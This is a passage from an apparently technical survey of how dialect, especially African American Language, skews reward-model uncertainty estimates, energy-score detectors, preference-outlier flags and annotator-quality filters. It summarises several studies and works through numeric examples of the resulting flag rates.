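The sum runs over the training comparisons, *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ represent the chosen and rejected answers, and *I* is the identity matrix. λ sets how strongly the method assumes small weights before it sees any data. The exact formula also weights each comparison, but *RewardUQ* omits this weighting to save computation.

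The expression looks like a Mahalanobis distance, but *H* is built from differences between answers rather than from the texts themselves. If both answers in every training pair are in the same variety, and dialect shifts both hidden states by the same amount, the shift cancels in *z*⁺ − *z*⁻. In the dialect direction, *H* then contains only λ, so training leaves the uncertainty about the weight on dialect unchanged.

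Suppose that λ is 1 and that 10,000 training comparisons have an average squared difference of 0.04 in some ordinary direction, so that *H* is 401 there. A text with a value of 1 in that direction has an uncertainty of 1/√401, or 0.05. If rewriting the text in AAL moves it by 0.2 in the dialect direction, its uncertainty rises to 0.21. Adding training comparisons in which both answers are in AAL would not lower this uncertainty. Adding AAL texts to the reference collection, however, lowers the Mahalanobis distance of AAL texts.

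A developer can reduce the effect by replacing *z* with *z*ᴬ − *z*ᴮ, which gives the uncertainty of the difference between the two rewards. These results follow from the formula under simplifying assumptions, and no study appears to have measured them. In practice, dialect will not shift the two hidden states by exactly the same amount, so some of the effect would remain.

Monte Carlo dropout is a way to approximate a Bayesian model with less computation. It repeats a prediction several times, switching off different random parts of one network each time, and measures the spread of the results. If the dialect offset differs between repetitions, the spread of the rewards grows as it does in an ensemble.

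### How well these methods find errors

*RewardUQ* compares an ensemble of small output networks, an ensemble of adapters that modify every layer, dropout, and the Bayesian method. The experiments used three preference datasets and models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but the adapters and dropout required too much compute to run on models above 4 billion. The main ranking score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones.

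The Bayesian method ranked highest in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of output networks on UltraFeedback, one of the three datasets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice between these two methods. Both did much better on hidden states from a model that had already learned to predict rewards than on those from a general-purpose model. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. They do not break down the results by language variety, so the ranking does not show which method dialect affects least.

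Uncertainty about the difference avoids the offsets, but it may still be a poor predictor of errors. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained ensembles to choose between two summaries and measured uncertainty as the variance of the members' probabilities instead of their rewards. They used a reward model trained on all the human data to judge each pair, so they knew the true probability of every choice. The rank correlation between the ensemble's uncertainty and its error was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean that uncertainty ordered the errors perfectly. Using the uncertainty to decide which comparisons people should label was no better than choosing at random.

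Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble's members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained language model. If so, the members could also share that model's weaknesses with a dialect and make the same wrong predictions. The ensemble's uncertainty would then be low for a user whom it serves badly. Gleave and Irving used models with at most 1.3 billion parameters, but starting every member from one pretrained model is still common.

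### The margin and the energy score

Two other measures need only the rewards that an ordinary reward model produces. The margin is the difference between the rewards of the two answers. A model's confidence in a choice is σ(|*r*₀ − *r*₁|), so a margin of 0.8 gives a confidence of 0.69 and a margin of zero gives 0.5. The margin does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because it is close to zero both when annotators were evenly split and when two answers are equally good, even if the model covers the user perfectly.

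The energy score uses the level of both rewards:

*S* = −log(e^(*r*₀) + e^(*r*₁))

A higher energy score means the model gave both answers low rewards. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) adapted this score from classifiers, which give each class a number that rises as an input becomes more like that class's training examples. If every class gets a low number, the input is probably unfamiliar. But a reward model learns to give high numbers to good answers, not to familiar ones. Two bad answers in SAE can therefore have the same energy score as two good answers in a variety the model penalizes.

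If a change of dialect lowers both rewards by *d*, the energy score rises by exactly *d*:

−log(e^(*r*₀ − *d*) + e^(*r*₁ − *d*)) = −log[e^(−*d*)(e^(*r*₀) + e^(*r*₁))] = *S* + *d*

The margin stays the same because (*r*₀ − *d*) − (*r*₁ − *d*) = *r*₀ − *r*₁. With rewards of 1.0 and 0.2 in SAE, the energy score is −1.37. If *d* is 0.4, the AAL rewards are 0.6 and −0.2 and the score is −0.97. The margin is 0.8 in both varieties, and the model gives the better answer a probability of 0.69 in both. The higher score brings the user closer to being flagged, although the model's prediction about them hasn't changed.

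Suppose that energy scores in SAE have a standard deviation of 0.4 and that the detector flags the highest 5% of them. If AAL raised the scores by 0.4, the detector would flag 26% of AAL conversations. The direction of the effect depends on the reward model. A variety that raised both rewards would lower the energy score, so the detector would be less likely to flag its speakers even when the reward model covered them poorly.

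LeVine and colleagues chose the energy score for practical reasons. It needs no access to the model's internals or its training data, which developers often do not release. It also detected randomly altered text better than confidence did. This may be partly because anything that lowers both rewards equally changes the energy score but cancels out of confidence. That sensitivity is useful for detecting unfamiliar text, but it causes false flags when the goal is to learn whether the model predicts a person's choices.

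### A detector tested on translations

The main test of the energy score used a change of language as the source of unfamiliarity. LeVine and colleagues took a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, and a set of English texts (the prompts), each with two summaries (the answers) that people had compared. They machine-translated both the texts and the summaries into French, Spanish and German, one language at a time, and treated all the translations as out-of-distribution. The table gives averages over the three languages.

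| Prompt | Answers | Accuracy | Calibration error | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | – |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 63.1 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 72.8 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 77.1 |

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. To calculate it, researchers group predictions by confidence and compare confidence with accuracy in each group. If predictions with 80% confidence are right 70% of the time, that group has a gap of 10 percentage points. The last column shows how well the energy score separated translated items from English ones.

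Apart from translation errors, translating a summary does not change its content, and the same people made the comparisons. The detector therefore had only a change of language to detect. An AUROC of 77 shows that it can partly tell French, Spanish and German from English. The test included no people with unusual preferences, so it does not show that the detector can find them, and a developer could not cite this kind of result as evidence that a detector finds poorly covered users.

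The flags on translated text pointed partly to a real problem. The reward model's accuracy fell by almost eight points when both parts were in another language, and an operator would want to know about such a drop. But the model still predicted 64.4% of these choices correctly, and the study did not check whether the energy score was higher for the wrong predictions than for the right ones. Some of the drop may also have come from machine translation making good summaries worse, rather than from the reward model's weakness in the language.

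The mismatch is clearest for translated prompts with English answers, a case similar to a user writing in one variety and getting answers in another. Accuracy fell by only two points, and calibration improved slightly. But if the study used the field's standard definition of its error rate, a threshold that flags 5% of English items would flag roughly 30% of the items with translated prompts. Most of the extra flags would fall on items that the model handled about as well as the English ones.

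These experiments used one reward model, one task and three European languages that are well represented on the web. Dialects of English might move the rewards less than these languages did, because they share most of their words with the training data. But annotators may attach a stigma to a dialect that they do not attach to French, and a reward model can learn that stigma from their comparisons.

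### Confidence that falls too slowly

LeVine and colleagues also made English text gradually less familiar by inserting, deleting and replacing random words. As the summaries became slightly unfamiliar, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. Confidence dropped enough to match accuracy only when the summaries were close to nonsense. Calibration was then better than on the original text, because the model was guessing and its confidence was correspondingly low.

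The translated summaries behaved like English summaries with about 15% of the words altered, which puts them in the overconfident range. Accuracy on fully translated items was 64.4% and calibration error was 19.8%, so average confidence could have been as high as 84%. The corresponding limit for the English items is 87%. If the model was near both limits, its confidence was about three points lower on the translated items than on the English ones, while its accuracy was eight points lower.

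Dialect text is probably also near the familiar end of this scale, although no experiment has shown this. If it is, a detector that relies on confidence would miss some users whose choices the reward model predicts badly. The energy score does not solve this, because it was also worse at detecting slight changes than large ones. The derivation explains why a detector that uses this score could flag AAL writers whose choices the model predicts correctly. The detector could also miss other AAL writers whose choices the model predicts wrongly with high confidence.

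### Confidence across languages and wordings

Recent research on confidence mostly concerns language models that answer questions with a known correct answer, not reward models. It still shows that a model's uncertainty changes with language, and that the direction of the change depends on the model.

In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight model families on human-translated multiple-choice questions covering more than 100 languages. On a 15-language test, LLaMA3, a model tuned mainly in English, had an average calibration error of 4.6% in English and 23.1% in the other languages. It was on average underconfident outside English, so a detector with one confidence threshold for everyone would flag its non-English users too often. Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English, so the same detector would tend to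 miss problems.

An average can also hide opposite errors within one model. LLaMA3 answered only 23.1% of the Chinese questions correctly, about what guessing among four options would give, and its calibration error was 41.9%. The most probable of four options always has a probability of at least 25%, so LLaMA3 was overconfident in Chinese on average.

Rescaling confidence separately for each language would fix only part of this. In all eight families, confidence was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones outside English. For LLaMA3, the AUROC was 80.4 in English and averaged 64.1 in other languages, and rescaling cannot change how a score ranks the answers. Training on more languages seems to help. Qwen3, whose training text covered 119 languages, had a calibration error of 12.1% in English and 13.7% in other languages, though Zhou and colleagues did not run an experiment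 to isolate the cause.

A change of language often comes with a change of subject, and the change of subject can affect a model's calibration more. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked two commercial models, before they answered each question, how likely they were to get it right. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a calibration error of 19.5% on English trivia and 20.5% on the same questions in Marathi, an Indian language. On 201 questions about local events, which native speakers wrote from Marathi news reports, the error was 42.1%. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the three figures were 7.1%, 12.2% and 37.8%. Kale cautions that the local questions differed from the translated ones in several ways, so their subject may not explain the whole gap.

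This result complicates the case against uncertainty scores. If Marathi speakers ask about things that are rare in the training data, high uncertainty about their questions can be justified, because it comes from the topics and not the language. A detector could then flag more of these speakers partly for a good reason, though that reason would be missing knowledge rather than unusual preferences.

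Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested smaller changes of wording within English. They applied ten ways of estimating confidence to 11 language models, using ten versions of the same instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". Rewording the instruction hardly changed the confidence estimates. On two of the question sets, the methods' average robustness was between 0.89 and 0.99, where 1 means no effect. This is mildly reassuring about dialect, but the rewordings were all in standard English and left the question unchanged.

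The same methods also hardly reacted when the meaning of the answer changed, with average sensitivities between 0.00 and 0.25. One method scored 0.00 because it estimates confidence from the question alone. Stability under rewording is therefore not enough for a detector, because a score that never changes would pass any test for dialect effects but find no poorly covered users.

The result most at odds with the general concern comes from *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, September 2026). The study tested Jev, a commercial "decision model" that chooses from a fixed list of options and gives a probability for each. Ibrahim and Zaki preregistered the prediction that Jev's calibration would be worse on Indian English than on other short texts. Instead, its calibration error was 6.3% on Indian English, compared with a median of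 15.7% on seven other tasks. Jev was also the best calibrated of the 22 models on the Indian English task, where the next best had an error of 18.1%.

This is evidence against assuming that every model's confidence fails on dialect text. It is weaker evidence about dialect as a confound, because the task was to name the dialect features in 266 pieces of text, which made dialect the subject of the question rather than an incidental trait of the person asking it. The task also had no SAE version, so the result compares different tasks rather than two varieties of the same text. Ibrahim and Zaki say that one test on one dialect cannot certify fairness. On another task, judging empathy in messages of support, the same model was at least 90% confident about 78% of the items and right about only 38% of those.

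## How reward penalties on a dialect make its speakers look like preference outliers

A detector can count how often a user picks the answer that the reward model scored higher. Dialect can distort even this signal, because the model's prediction depends on how the prompt and answers are written. If a model gives an answer in AAL a lower score than the same answer in SAE, a user who picks the AAL answer for its content will seem to disagree with the model.

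### Accuracy on items rewritten in AAL

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this kind. It covers 17 reward models with about 2 to 20 billion parameters, all of which did well on RewardBench, a standard English test. Each RewardBench item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse answer, and a model is right if it scores the better answer higher. Twelve of the models output a score directly. The other five are language models trained on preferences without a separate reward model, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). Their reward for an answer depends on how much more probable the answer became during that training.

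Mire and colleagues removed the items that contained code, leaving 1,843, and used rule-based programs to rewrite the prompts and both answers in AAL. The models averaged about 78% accuracy on the SAE items and 74% on the AAL items. Accuracy fell for all 17 models, by 1 to 7 points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. The most accurate model, a 20-billion-parameter version of InternLM2, fell from 89% to 85%.

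A drop of four percentage points on 1,843 items is a net change of about 74 items, but many more verdicts may have changed. For example, the drop would be the same if the model newly misjudged 150 items and newly got 76 right.

Some of the changed rankings concern safety. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model gave the higher score to a refusal. When the prompt and answers were in AAL ("What my partner iPhone PIN?"), it gave the higher score to an answer that supplied a PIN. In another case, a request for help with blood test results, only the dialect of the answers changed. The model gave the higher score to the answer that recommended a doctor when the answers were in SAE, and to the answer that offered to read the results when they were in AAL.

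Mire and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contained too little AAL. They ran a dialect classifier on samples from the public preference datasets used to train these models and found that AAL was scarce in all of them. They call this explanation plausible but partial. The training data of some models is also not fully public.

### Lower scores for the same answer

Accuracy shows only which of two answers scores higher, so Mire and colleagues measured the penalty itself by comparing each answer's score in SAE with its score in AAL. They report the average difference as an effect size, in standard deviations. On the RewardBench items, every model scored the SAE versions higher on average, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03 and a mean of 0.68. If the unit is the standard deviation of the paired differences, as is usual for this kind of test, and the differences are roughly normal,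 an effect of 0.68 means that the SAE version scores higher in about 75% of pairs.

Writing the prompt in AAL hardly reduced the penalty on AAL answers. All 17 models still scored the SAE answer higher than the AAL answer that matched the prompt's variety, with an average effect of 0.57, compared with 0.62 when the prompt was in SAE.

The penalty was no longer consistent on human-written text. Mire and colleagues scored 2,365 pairs, mostly tweets in AAL with SAE versions by human translators. Six models scored the SAE versions significantly higher, nine scored the AAL versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. The effects ranged from 0.34 in favour of SAE to 0.65 in favour of AAL and averaged close to zero. The three models that favoured AAL most were all DPO models.

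Mire and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the kind of text. Reward models learn from prompts and answers, while this collection consists mainly of social media posts with no prompts. The researchers had to score each post as an answer to an empty prompt, and they acknowledge that the effect is unclear.

The direction of the rewriting may also matter, although Mire and colleagues do not discuss it. In the RewardBench items, the SAE text is the original and the AAL text is the altered copy. In most of the human pairs, the AAL text is the original. If reward models tend to score an altered text lower than its original, this would increase the measured dialect penalty on RewardBench and reduce it on the tweets.

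Mire and colleagues also used the classifier to measure how strongly each human-written text resembled AAL. Nine of the 17 models gave lower rewards to texts that resembled AAL more, which they take as partial support for the RewardBench result. But the texts differed in content, so this comparison is weaker evidence about dialect than the matched pairs.

### When only the prompt is in AAL

Yang tested ten other reward models, most of them newer, in a setup closer to ordinary use. Each model scored the same correct answer to every ReDial problem twice, once after the SAE version of the problem and once after the AAL version. Since only the prompt changed, the difference in reward measures the effect of the user's dialect on the answer's score.

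The table shows the average reward after the SAE prompt minus the average after the AAL prompt. Reward models use different scales, so the last column shows each gap divided by the standard deviation of the differences, which is calculated from Yang's test statistics.

| Reward model | Average gap | Standardized gap |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork Llama 3B | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Skywork Qwen 4B | +0.32 | +0.22 |
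| Skywork Llama 8B | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.48 | +0.42 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| QRM Llama 8B | +0.01 | +0.14 |
| QRM Gemma 27B | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Ai2 Llama 8B, from the base model | +0.41 | +0.35 |
| Ai2 Llama 8B, from the instruction-tuned model | −0.19 | −0.31 |
| Ai2 Llama 70B | +0.03 | +0.06 |

Five models gave significantly higher rewards after SAE prompts and three after AAL prompts. The other two, Skywork's Llama 3B and Gemma 27B, showed no significant difference. A model's maker does not predict the direction, since Skywork's two Qwen models favoured SAE and its Llama 8B model slightly favoured AAL.

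The direction of the difference also varied by task. Averaged over the ten models, rewards on programming problems were 0.43 higher after SAE prompts. Rewards were higher after AAL prompts on logic problems (by 0.08) and planning problems (by 0.14), and mathematics problems showed no significant difference. These averages combine raw rewards, so models with a wider reward scale influence them more. All four effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation.

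The clearest reversal is between two 8-billion-parameter reward models from Ai2, a research institute. The one built on the plain version of Llama favoured SAE prompts, and the one built on the instruction-tuned version favoured AAL prompts. Yang concludes that instruction tuning reversed the dialect gap rather than removing it. However, the comparison is between two finished reward models, so other differences between them could have contributed.

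Yang also scored single words and pieces of words as answers to a request to name the greatest thing ever. Those that appeared only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", got higher rewards on average than those that appeared only in SAE texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation and appeared for all five dialects, though it was close to zero for Indian English. Yang takes this as evidence that the penalties on whole texts do not come from low rewards for dialect words. However, the two groups were not matched for meaning, so "lil" may score higher than "Calculate" for reasons unrelated to dialect.

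### A uniform penalty or an unstable one

The best evidence for a uniform penalty is that all 17 models scored SAE answers higher on the RewardBench items, whichever variety the prompt was in, and became less accurate in AAL. But the penalty's sign differed between models on the human-written pairs, and between both models and tasks in Yang's experiment, which is the best evidence that the penalty is unstable.

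The studies conflict less than they seem to, because Mire and colleagues changed the dialect of the answer, while Yang changed only the dialect of the prompt. A reward model might score AAL answers lower and still react very little to an AAL prompt. The largest standardized gap in Yang's experiment was 0.42, below the average effects of 0.57 to 0.68 that Mire and colleagues found for RewardBench answers.

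The tests also differ in who or what wrote the AAL. Programs produced it in every test that showed a large and uniform penalty. AAL speakers wrote the AAL in ReDial and most of it in the human pairs, and in both the effect was small on average and changed sign. Part of the uniform penalty could therefore be a reaction to unnatural text. But the human-written tests have weaknesses too, since one used no prompts and the other never put the answers in AAL. Mire and colleagues call for a collection of prompts and answers that AAL speakers write in both varieties, which would help settle the question.

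An effect that varies between reward models is not much safer for a detector than a uniform one, because an operator normally uses a single reward model, and that model has a particular bias whatever the average over many models is. The evidence rules out a standard correction for AAL that an operator could apply to any reward model without testing it.

### Reward models in other languages

Reward models are also less accurate outside English, though the size of the drop varies widely between models. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *M-REWARDBENCH*, translated RewardBench into 23 languages and tested about 25 models. Ordinary reward models and DPO models lost more than 8% on average compared with English, and the worst lost more than 13%. General language models prompted to judge the answers lost only 3% on average. BTRM, one of the ordinary reward models, was also among the worst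 affected in Mire and colleagues' test, where its accuracy fell from 82% in SAE to 75% in AAL. On the translated benchmark it scored 75.5% in Portuguese and 60.5% in Greek.

Gureja and colleagues also checked how often a model chose the same answer in another language as it did in English. No model was fully consistent, and the more accurate models were not always more consistent. Most of the changes were in general chat, with fewer on problems that have a verifiable answer. This matters for a detector because people's choices between chat answers are the most likely to reveal their preferences.

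These models are now two years old, and newer ones score higher. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) reports an average of 88.2% over the same 23 languages for Skywork's Qwen 8B reward model, whose preference training used only English. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general language model prompted as a judge, averaged 90.8%. The best average in 2024 was 83.5%, from GPT-4 Turbo. *CROCO* gives no English scores, so these results show progress in other languages but not whether the gap with English has closed. The Skywork model scored between 90.2% and 91.3% in the six European languages listed separately, and so averaged about 87.3% in the other 17. The Qwen judge was more even across languages, averaging 91.3% in those six and 90.6% in the rest.

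A reward model can be accurate in many languages and still change its scores with dialect. The same Skywork model had the largest gap in Yang's experiment, with rewards 0.48 lower after AAL prompts. For scale, when Zhang and colleagues used this model to score answers in seven languages, the scores within each language had a standard deviation of about 6, and the language averages differed by at most about 0.9.

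A shift of 0.48 is only 0.08 standard deviations when the standard deviation is 6. If a detector flagged the 5% of messages with the lowest rewards, the shift would raise the rate for AAL messages to about 6%. If it instead averaged each user's rewards over 25 independent messages and used a cutoff that flagged 5% of SAE writers, it would flag about 11% of AAL writers. These estimates are rough because they combine a gap from reasoning problems with a spread from a broader set of prompts.

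The language of the prompt can also change which answer a reward model scores higher. In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) took the reward from a DPO model trained on English preferences and compared its choices with GPT-4o's on 100 pairs of answers per language. The two agreed on 71% of the English pairs, but on only 54% when the prompts and answers were both in German. Replacing the German prompt with an English one that requested a reply in German raised agreement on the German answers to 67%. Spanish, Russian and French showed the same pattern. When the answers were translated into English, agreement fell to between 46% and 48%. With 100 pairs, each figure has a standard error of about five percentage points, and GPT-4o's choices may also depend on the language.

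### How a penalty turns into disagreement

For example, a tenant might write in AAL and have the same preferences as the people whose comparisons trained the reward model. If both answers to the question about late fees were in SAE, answer A, which names the relevant law, would score 1.0 and answer B would score 0.2. The tenant prefers answer A, and the model would give that choice a probability of 0.69. A detector that uses the negative logarithm of this probability would add 0.37 to the tenant's record.

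Suppose the model takes 1.0 off any answer in AAL, and the assistant offers answer A in AAL and answer B in SAE. A now scores 0.0 and B still scores 0.2, so the probability of the tenant's choice falls to 0.45. The detector adds 0.80 and counts the choice as a disagreement. The tenant chose A for its content, but the record looks the same as one from a person who doesn't want to hear about the law.

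If both answers are in AAL, a uniform penalty cancels, as it does in the margin, but an uneven one does not. Let *s* be the score of an answer in SAE and *d* the amount that the rewriting takes off. The difference that decides the prediction is

*r*(A) − *r*(B) = [*s*(A) − *s*(B)] − [*d*(A) − *d*(B)]

In the tenant's case, the model's prediction flips only if A loses at least 0.8 more than B. This could happen because A has more dialect features or because the model misreads one of them. If A loses 1.2 and B loses 0.1, A scores −0.2 and B scores 0.1, so the model predicts the wrong choice.

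Mire and colleagues could find both a large penalty on AAL answers and a drop in accuracy of only four points because their accuracy test compared answers in the same variety. The uniform part of the penalty cancelled out, and only the uneven part could change which answer scored higher. When a detector compares answers in different varieties, the whole penalty affects the result.

Such mixed pairs are probably rare, because a reward model that penalizes AAL answers steers the assistant away from writing them. They are more likely when a developer deliberately varies the style of the answers or when the user asks for AAL.

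Some users may choose an answer because it is in AAL. A model that penalizes AAL then mispredicts a real preference, and a flag on that user is correct. But the designers of a detector cannot assume that every AAL speaker has this preference. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy than one that used SAE. A single choice of an AAL answer doesn't show whether the person wanted the dialect or the content.

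### What a four-point gap does to the flag rate

The average accuracies of 78% and 74% can be turned into flag rates. Suppose that one user writes and reads SAE and agrees with the reward model on 78% of comparisons, and that another writes and reads AAL and agrees on 74%. Their values are the same, and the gap comes entirely from the model's weaker reading of AAL. The detector flags anyone who agrees with the model fewer than 70 times in 100. If each choice is independent and the user agrees with probability *p*, the chance of a flag is

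P(flag) = Σ C(100, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* from 0 to 69

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 100 comparisons are agreements. This gives about 2% for the SAE user and 15% for the AAL user. The table adds a longer history and a stricter cutoff.

| Comparisons | Flag below | Agrees on 78% | Agrees on 74% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 agreements | 2% | 15% |
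| 400 | 280 agreements | under 0.01% | 3% |
| 100 | 76 agreements | 27% | 63% |
| 400 | 304 agreements | 15% | 80% |

With 400 comparisons and the cutoff still at 70%, both users are less likely to be flagged because their true rates of agreement are above the cutoff. The extra data reduces noise, but the four-point bias remains. The AAL user is about seven times as likely as the SAE user to be flagged after 100 comparisons, and more than 300 times as likely after 400. When the cutoff lies between the two users' true rates of agreement, as at 76%, the longer history raises the AAL user's chance of being flagged from 63% to 80%.

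The gap also makes flags less reliable for AAL writers. On one benchmark in Zhao and colleagues' study, an ordinary reward model correctly predicted about 57% of the choices made by users with rare preferences. With 100 comparisons and a cutoff of 70, the detector would flag more than 99% of such users. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 SAE writers, 50 have preferences this unusual and the rest agree with the model on 78% of comparisons. The detector would flag nearly all of the 50 and about 20 others, so roughly 70% of its flags would be correct. Among 1,000 AAL writers with the same mix of preferences, it would flag nearly all of the 50 and about 145 others, so only about a quarter of its flags would be correct. An operator who looked only at the flags would see nearly three times as many apparent preference outliers among AAL writers, although the two groups have the same preferences.

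The result depends on the model. BTRM's accuracies are 82% and 75%, so a cutoff of 70 correct out of 100 gives flag rates of about 0.1% and 10%, respectively.

These figures assume that choices are independent. But a user may ask several questions about the same subject, and the model may get them all wrong for the same reason. Four hundred related comparisons carry less information than 400 independent ones, so the noise would shrink more slowly than the table shows.

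Accuracy on a benchmark also stands in here for agreement with a person. RewardBench's labels come partly from human annotators and partly from the assumption that a stronger language model wrote the better answer. Mire and colleagues also assume that the better answer remains better after the rewriting. Real users often choose between two good answers, so their agreement with the model could be lower than 78% in any variety. An operator would therefore have to set the cutoff from actual users' choices.

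The 74% is also a figure for items in which the prompt and both answers are in AAL. Someone who writes in AAL will usually get answers in SAE, and neither Yang nor Mire and colleagues measured accuracy in that case. When LeVine and colleagues translated only the prompts into other European languages, accuracy fell by two points. If AAL prompts had the same effect, the user would agree with the model on 76% of comparisons and have about a 7% chance of being flagged after 100 of them, still about three times the SAE user's chance.

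## How dialect speakers come to be treated as low-quality users

An operator may conclude that a user who repeatedly disagrees with the reward model is careless, when in fact the model covers that user poorly. Developers have good reason to look for carelessness, because a reward model trained on careless answers learns preferences that nobody holds. Crowd workers earn more by working faster, as Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) note in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, so some ignore the instructions, click at random, give the same answer throughout or let software answer for them.

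*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes how researchers screened the annotators for a preference dataset. They removed more than 350 annotators who had failed several checks. Some checks concerned behaviour, such as whether the annotator was paying attention, and others concerned writing. Annotators had to explain 28% of their choices in their own words, and the researchers removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations or seemed to have used AI to write them.

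A behaviour filter uses a person's answers or response times, so dialect matters only if it changes those. A text filter scores the writing itself, for example by its fluency, perplexity or resemblance to machine-written text, so dialect can change the score even if every answer stays the same.

### Scoring annotators by their answers

Fleisig and colleagues compared three common behaviour filters. Each gives every annotator a reliability score, and a developer then removes the people with the lowest scores.

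**MACE** (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) takes in everyone's answers and assumes that each question has one true answer *t*. An annotator *j* gives the true answer with probability θⱼ, called their competence. Otherwise they ignore the question and answer from a fixed habit ζⱼ, such as always choosing "no". The probability that they give answer *a* is

P(*a* | *t*) = θⱼ · 1[*a* = *t*] + (1 − θⱼ) · ζⱼ(*a*)

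where 1[*a* = *t*] is 1 if the answer is true and 0 if it is not. Nobody tells MACE the true answers. It estimates them together with the competences, so the truth usually ends up close to the majority's view. Suppose an honest annotator differs from the majority on 30% of two-option questions, and her habit would pick each option half the time. Her 70% agreement then gives a competence of 0.4, because 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The formula can explain her sincere disagreements only as lapses.

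CrowdTruth represents each worker's answer to a question as a list of zeros and ones, and measures agreement by cosine similarity. If eight of nine other workers choose A and one chooses B, a tenth worker's similarity to their combined answers is 0.99 for choosing A and 0.12 for choosing B. If the others split five to four, the similarities are 0.78 and 0.62. A worker's quality score is their average similarity to other individuals multiplied by their average similarity to the combined answers of the rest. Ambiguous questions and agreement with low-scoring workers count for less. Members of a small group who agree mainly with one another may therefore gain little from that agreement.

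*Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) describes CrowdTruth's rule for finding spammers, which marks workers whose agreement scores fall outside the standard deviation for the task. The researchers intend the rule to catch people who constantly disagree, not to punish minority views, and they check a sample by hand. But if the scores are normally distributed, about 16% of workers will score more than one standard deviation below average on any one measure, even when nobody is spamming.

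**Average Cohen's kappa** compares each annotator with every other annotator in turn. Kappa is agreement corrected for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of questions on which two people agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. The method assumes that a bad annotator agrees with others little more than chance. Suppose that 10% of annotators share a minority view, that people agree on 95% of questions within each group and 70% across groups, and that chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then 0.9 within a group and 0.4 across groups. An annotator's average kappa is about 0.85 in the majority and 0.45 in the minority, although both groups are equally careful.

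None of these methods uses what annotators write, but dialect can still affect annotators' answers. Deas and colleagues cite research in which prejudice leads people to label AAL as toxic disproportionately often. An AAL speaker who correctly judges an AAL message harmless could then disagree with all the other annotators. This is an inference about the filters, because Fleisig and colleagues did not test dialect.

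### What the filters removed

Fleisig and colleagues needed data that still included the answers of known spammers, and only two of the 22 datasets they considered were usable. In DICES-350, 123 people rated the same 350 items for harmful language, and the dataset's creators labelled 19 of the raters as spammers. In the second, a survey, 207 workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk answered 16 questions about their work. This dataset included 40 labelled spammers.

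A developer who removes nobody correctly classifies 85% of the people in DICES and 81% of those in the survey, because those people are honest. Removing *k* people, of whom *s* are spammers, changes that accuracy by (2*s* − *k*)/*N*, where *N* is the number of annotators. Accuracy therefore rises only if more than half of the people removed are spammers. In the survey, no method beat removing nobody at any cutoff, so at least half of the people removed were honest in every case.

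MACE and kappa did better on DICES, where they beat that baseline as long as they removed fewer than 10% of annotators. They worked best when they removed 2% to 4%, which is at most five people, so at least 14 of the 19 spammers would remain.

In the survey, the average answers stayed close to those of the honest annotators until a filter removed about 5% of people, then drifted away as it removed more. On DICES, CrowdTruth caused this drift fastest and reduced the variety of answers most.

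The filters performed poorly partly because they were better at detecting random answers than the behaviour of real spammers. Most real spammers answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time, which made them less random than honest annotators. In a simulation with spammers who clicked at random, all three methods beat the baseline. When the simulated spammers always gave the most common answer, CrowdTruth failed on both datasets. MACE found all of them in DICES but failed in the survey, where most questions had the same most common answer, so spammers who repeated it appeared competent.

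The study covers only two datasets, and some of the original spammer labels may be wrong. It still shows that disagreement is a poor sign of spam when people have real differences of opinion. It does not show that the filters remove dialect speakers more often than others.

A filter can avoid penalizing disagreement by comparing each person's answers with their other answers instead of with other people's. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each annotator's answers varied within a theme, relative to how much they would vary if the same person answered at random. Someone with unusual but consistent views would pass. The scores varied continuously, with no gap between good and bad annotators, so a developer still has to choose a cutoff.

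Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding evidence such as time spent and questions with known answers. These checks don't depend on agreement about subjective matters, although an honest second-language reader could presumably fail a test question written in formal English.

### Giving each group its own answer

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) replaces MACE's assumption that each question has one true answer with a separate true answer for each group of annotators. In this model, an annotator who is not spamming gives their own group's answer. In the example above, the minority annotator agreed with the majority on 70% of questions and with her group on 95%. Her competence rises from 0.4 to 0.9 when measured against her group's answers, still assuming that she picks the two answers equally often when spamming.

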